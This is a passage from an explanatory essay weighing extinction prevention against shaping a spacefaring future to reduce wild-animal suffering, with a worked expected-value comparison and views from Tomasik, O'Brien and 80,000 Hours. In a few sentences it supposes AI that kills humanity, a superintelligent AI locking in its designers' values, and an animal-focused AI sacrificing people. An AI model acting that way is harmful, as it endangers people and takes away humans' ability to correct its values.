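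Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never exploited the other player first. Opponents and supporters of space expansion could start small. If one side would give money to promote space settlement and the other would give the same amount to oppose it, both could fund a project they agree on instead. Hostility would also hurt the cause. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and Tomasik worries that they'd turn away from the cause if they associated it with a threat to humanity.

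A bargain with today's enthusiasts for space expansion can affect laws, research and the instructions people give to AI, though it can't bind settlers who live a thousand years from now. Tomasik notes that cooperating is also beneficial if he is wrong and expansion turns out to reduce suffering, a possibility he puts at about 30%.

### Preventing extinction and shaping what survivors do

Tomasik concludes that people worried about suffering should work on making a spacefaring future more humane, rather than on whether there will be one. The formula helps to show when this is the better use of effort. Return to the first case, where $D$ was $H$ − 4.3, and suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Lowering that chance by one percentage point is worth

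$$0.01 \times (H-4.3)$$

Lowering the chance that survivors spread wildlife from 5% to 4% is worth

$$0.9 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.9$$

where 0.9 is the chance that there are survivors to influence. The two are equal when $H$ is 94.3. If $H$ is only 10, shaping what survivors do is worth about 16 times as much. If $H$ is 1,000, preventing extinction is worth about 11 times as much. So a person who expects a wonderful future for humans and machines should worry first about reaching it, even if she cares about wild animals. Someone who expects the good and bad in the rest of the future roughly to cancel should worry more about what survivors do with nature.

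This comparison assumes equal changes in probability, but one change may be harder to bring about than the other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to influence people's values for millions of years. Extinction can't be undone, whereas a campaign for animals may fade within a generation. They add that nobody knows how much easier prevention is, and that people who prioritize reducing suffering will probably prefer work that improves the future directly.

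AI could reduce the difference in urgency between preventing extinction and improving the treatment of animals. O'Brien warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it, for example because a superintelligent AI enforces its designers' values. If lock-in might happen within decades, the two would be equally urgent.

*Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a related case. Its writer accepts that misaligned AI might destroy humanity but worries more about an advanced civilization that survives and does terrible things. The writer is more concerned about wild animals than farmed ones, because nearly everyone already opposes the suffering of farmed animals. That may be too hopeful, since people have opposed such suffering for decades while eating more meat. But the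 contrast is reasonable, because many people think a wild forest with its predators and parasites is fine as it is.

80,000 Hours recommends working on these futures as well as on extinction, and some measures could help with both. If developers learn to build AI that reliably follows instructions, humanity is more likely to survive, and people will be better able to make AI respect a ban on seeding planets. But someone would still have to ask for the ban, because AI that goes well for humans won't necessarily go well for animals. Eckerström Liedholm puts the chance that it will at about 30%.

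The aims can also conflict, since an AI with very strong concern for animals might sacrifice people. Discouraging people from spreading wildlife carries much less of that risk. By O'Brien's lowest figures, cutting the chance of spreading wildlife to a single planet by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent as much suffering on average as ending all animal farming for more than a thousand years. This assumes the planet would keep its animals for a billion years and that their lives would be as bad as he thinks. If wild animals' lives are good, the same measure would prevent happiness instead.
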